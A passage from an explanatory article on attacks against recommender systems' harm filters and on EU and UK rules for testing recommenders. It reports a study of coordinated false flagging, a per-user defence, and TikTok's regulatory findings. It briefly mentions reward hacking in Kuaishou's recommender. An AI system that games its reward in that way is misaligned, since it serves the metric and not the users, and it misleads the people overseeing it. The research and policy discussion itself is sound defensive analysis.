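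Such a group of 40 users lowered the quality of other people's recommendations by up to 20%, measured by how well the ranking put relevant videos near the top. When the group flagged 10% of its videos, up to 80% of recommendations were repeats. Other users also saw fewer unwanted videos, so a platform that monitored only its safety target would have recorded an improvement.

These worst cases require attackers to know the hidden risk scores and flag the videos with the lowest ones. In one comparison, attackers who knew the scores and made up 0.2% of users reduced quality by about 10%. The same number of attackers reduced it by about 2% when they flagged the most-liked videos, which anyone can identify.

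The attackers could not choose which videos to suppress. Flagging one category of video reduced its exposure no more than flagging the same number of videos at random, because the cut-off depends on how many items people flag, not which ones. But De Toni and colleagues kept the risk model fixed. If a platform retrained the model on the false flags, the model might start to rate the whole category as risky. Twitter's 2023 system, by contrast, was vulnerable to coordinated attacks on a single account.

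The proposed defence gives each user a separate cut-off based only on their own flags, so false flags affect only the feeds of the people who make them. Against the strongest attack, this cut the number of repeated videos by about 99% and improved recommendation quality, while still meeting the safety target. However, the system has little information for setting a cut-off for someone who has never flagged anything, and other people's flags no longer help. De Toni and colleagues suggest giving new users a preset tolerance. They tested all this on recorded data, without live users.

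### What European and British law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act places its strictest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess systemic risks, including risks to mental well-being, and consider how the design of their recommenders affects those risks. The text of the law in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* also requires them to analyse intentional manipulation of the service, including automated exploitation, which is the closest it comes to requiring them to consider how an attacker would act.

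Platforms must then reduce the risks they find. The law's list of optional measures, to be used where they apply, includes "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems, including their recommender systems" (reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). An explanatory passage, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, adds that platforms may need to correct the criteria behind their recommendations, which could include ranking weights. DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) contrasts this continuing duty with the "break-glass" measures that platforms take when they choose. After the Capitol riot, for example, Facebook capped the weight on live video at 60, having previously allowed it to reach 600.

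Large platforms must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, as Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, and outside testers can compare the usual feed with it. Independent auditors check the platforms' safeguards. According to the law firm Freshfields, regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tested it, and the Commission can order access to the algorithms. Approved researchers can obtain data. Records of what users saw would help them estimate how common a failure is, but to find new failures they need a ranker they can query with new items.

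The European Commission has begun to use the law against recommenders. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the Act (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*), which TikTok called "categorically false". In November it announced a second finding, about the "rabbit hole effect" of the recommender itself (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Officials described this as the EU's first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). They said TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments but had not analysed them properly.

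Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists changes that the Commission suggested. TikTok could rely more on users' explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test its algorithm regularly. Each change would need a retest. Without viewing time, the starvation diet video from the earlier example would still rank first on comments alone. Giving "not interested" clicks more weight could help users but could also make coordinated flagging more effective.

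TikTok told Reuters that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and that users have direct control over what they see, according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. The finding is preliminary, and TikTok can contest it before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also requires risk assessments that take account of a service's algorithms. They cover illegal content and, on services that children are likely to use, content that is harmful to children. In its December 2024 code of practice on illegal content, the regulator, Ofcom, recommends that platforms collect safety measurements when they test recommender changes on live users, to see whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. This applies to platforms that already run such tests and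 have at least a medium risk of two or more kinds of illegal harm. In its April 2025 code for children, Ofcom recommends that riskier services keep material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds.

Under the UK's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can require a company to demonstrate or test its algorithms. The Act gave outside researchers no general right to data, but a 2025 law lets ministers create one.

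Neither the EU law nor the British one explicitly requires a platform to search for harmful content that scores highly under its own reward. A platform that compares average harm before and after a ranking change, as Ofcom's code recommends, could miss a rare but severe failure. The European Commission could still treat a search for such content as a reasonable safeguard for a particular platform, since the EU law mentions both testing and manipulation.

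Two companies, Twitter and Kuaishou, have published work that comes close to red-teaming a recommender. Twitter held a contest in which outsiders tested a photo cropper. Kuaishou described reward hacking, but it did not find the problem through a deliberate search or measure harm to viewers.
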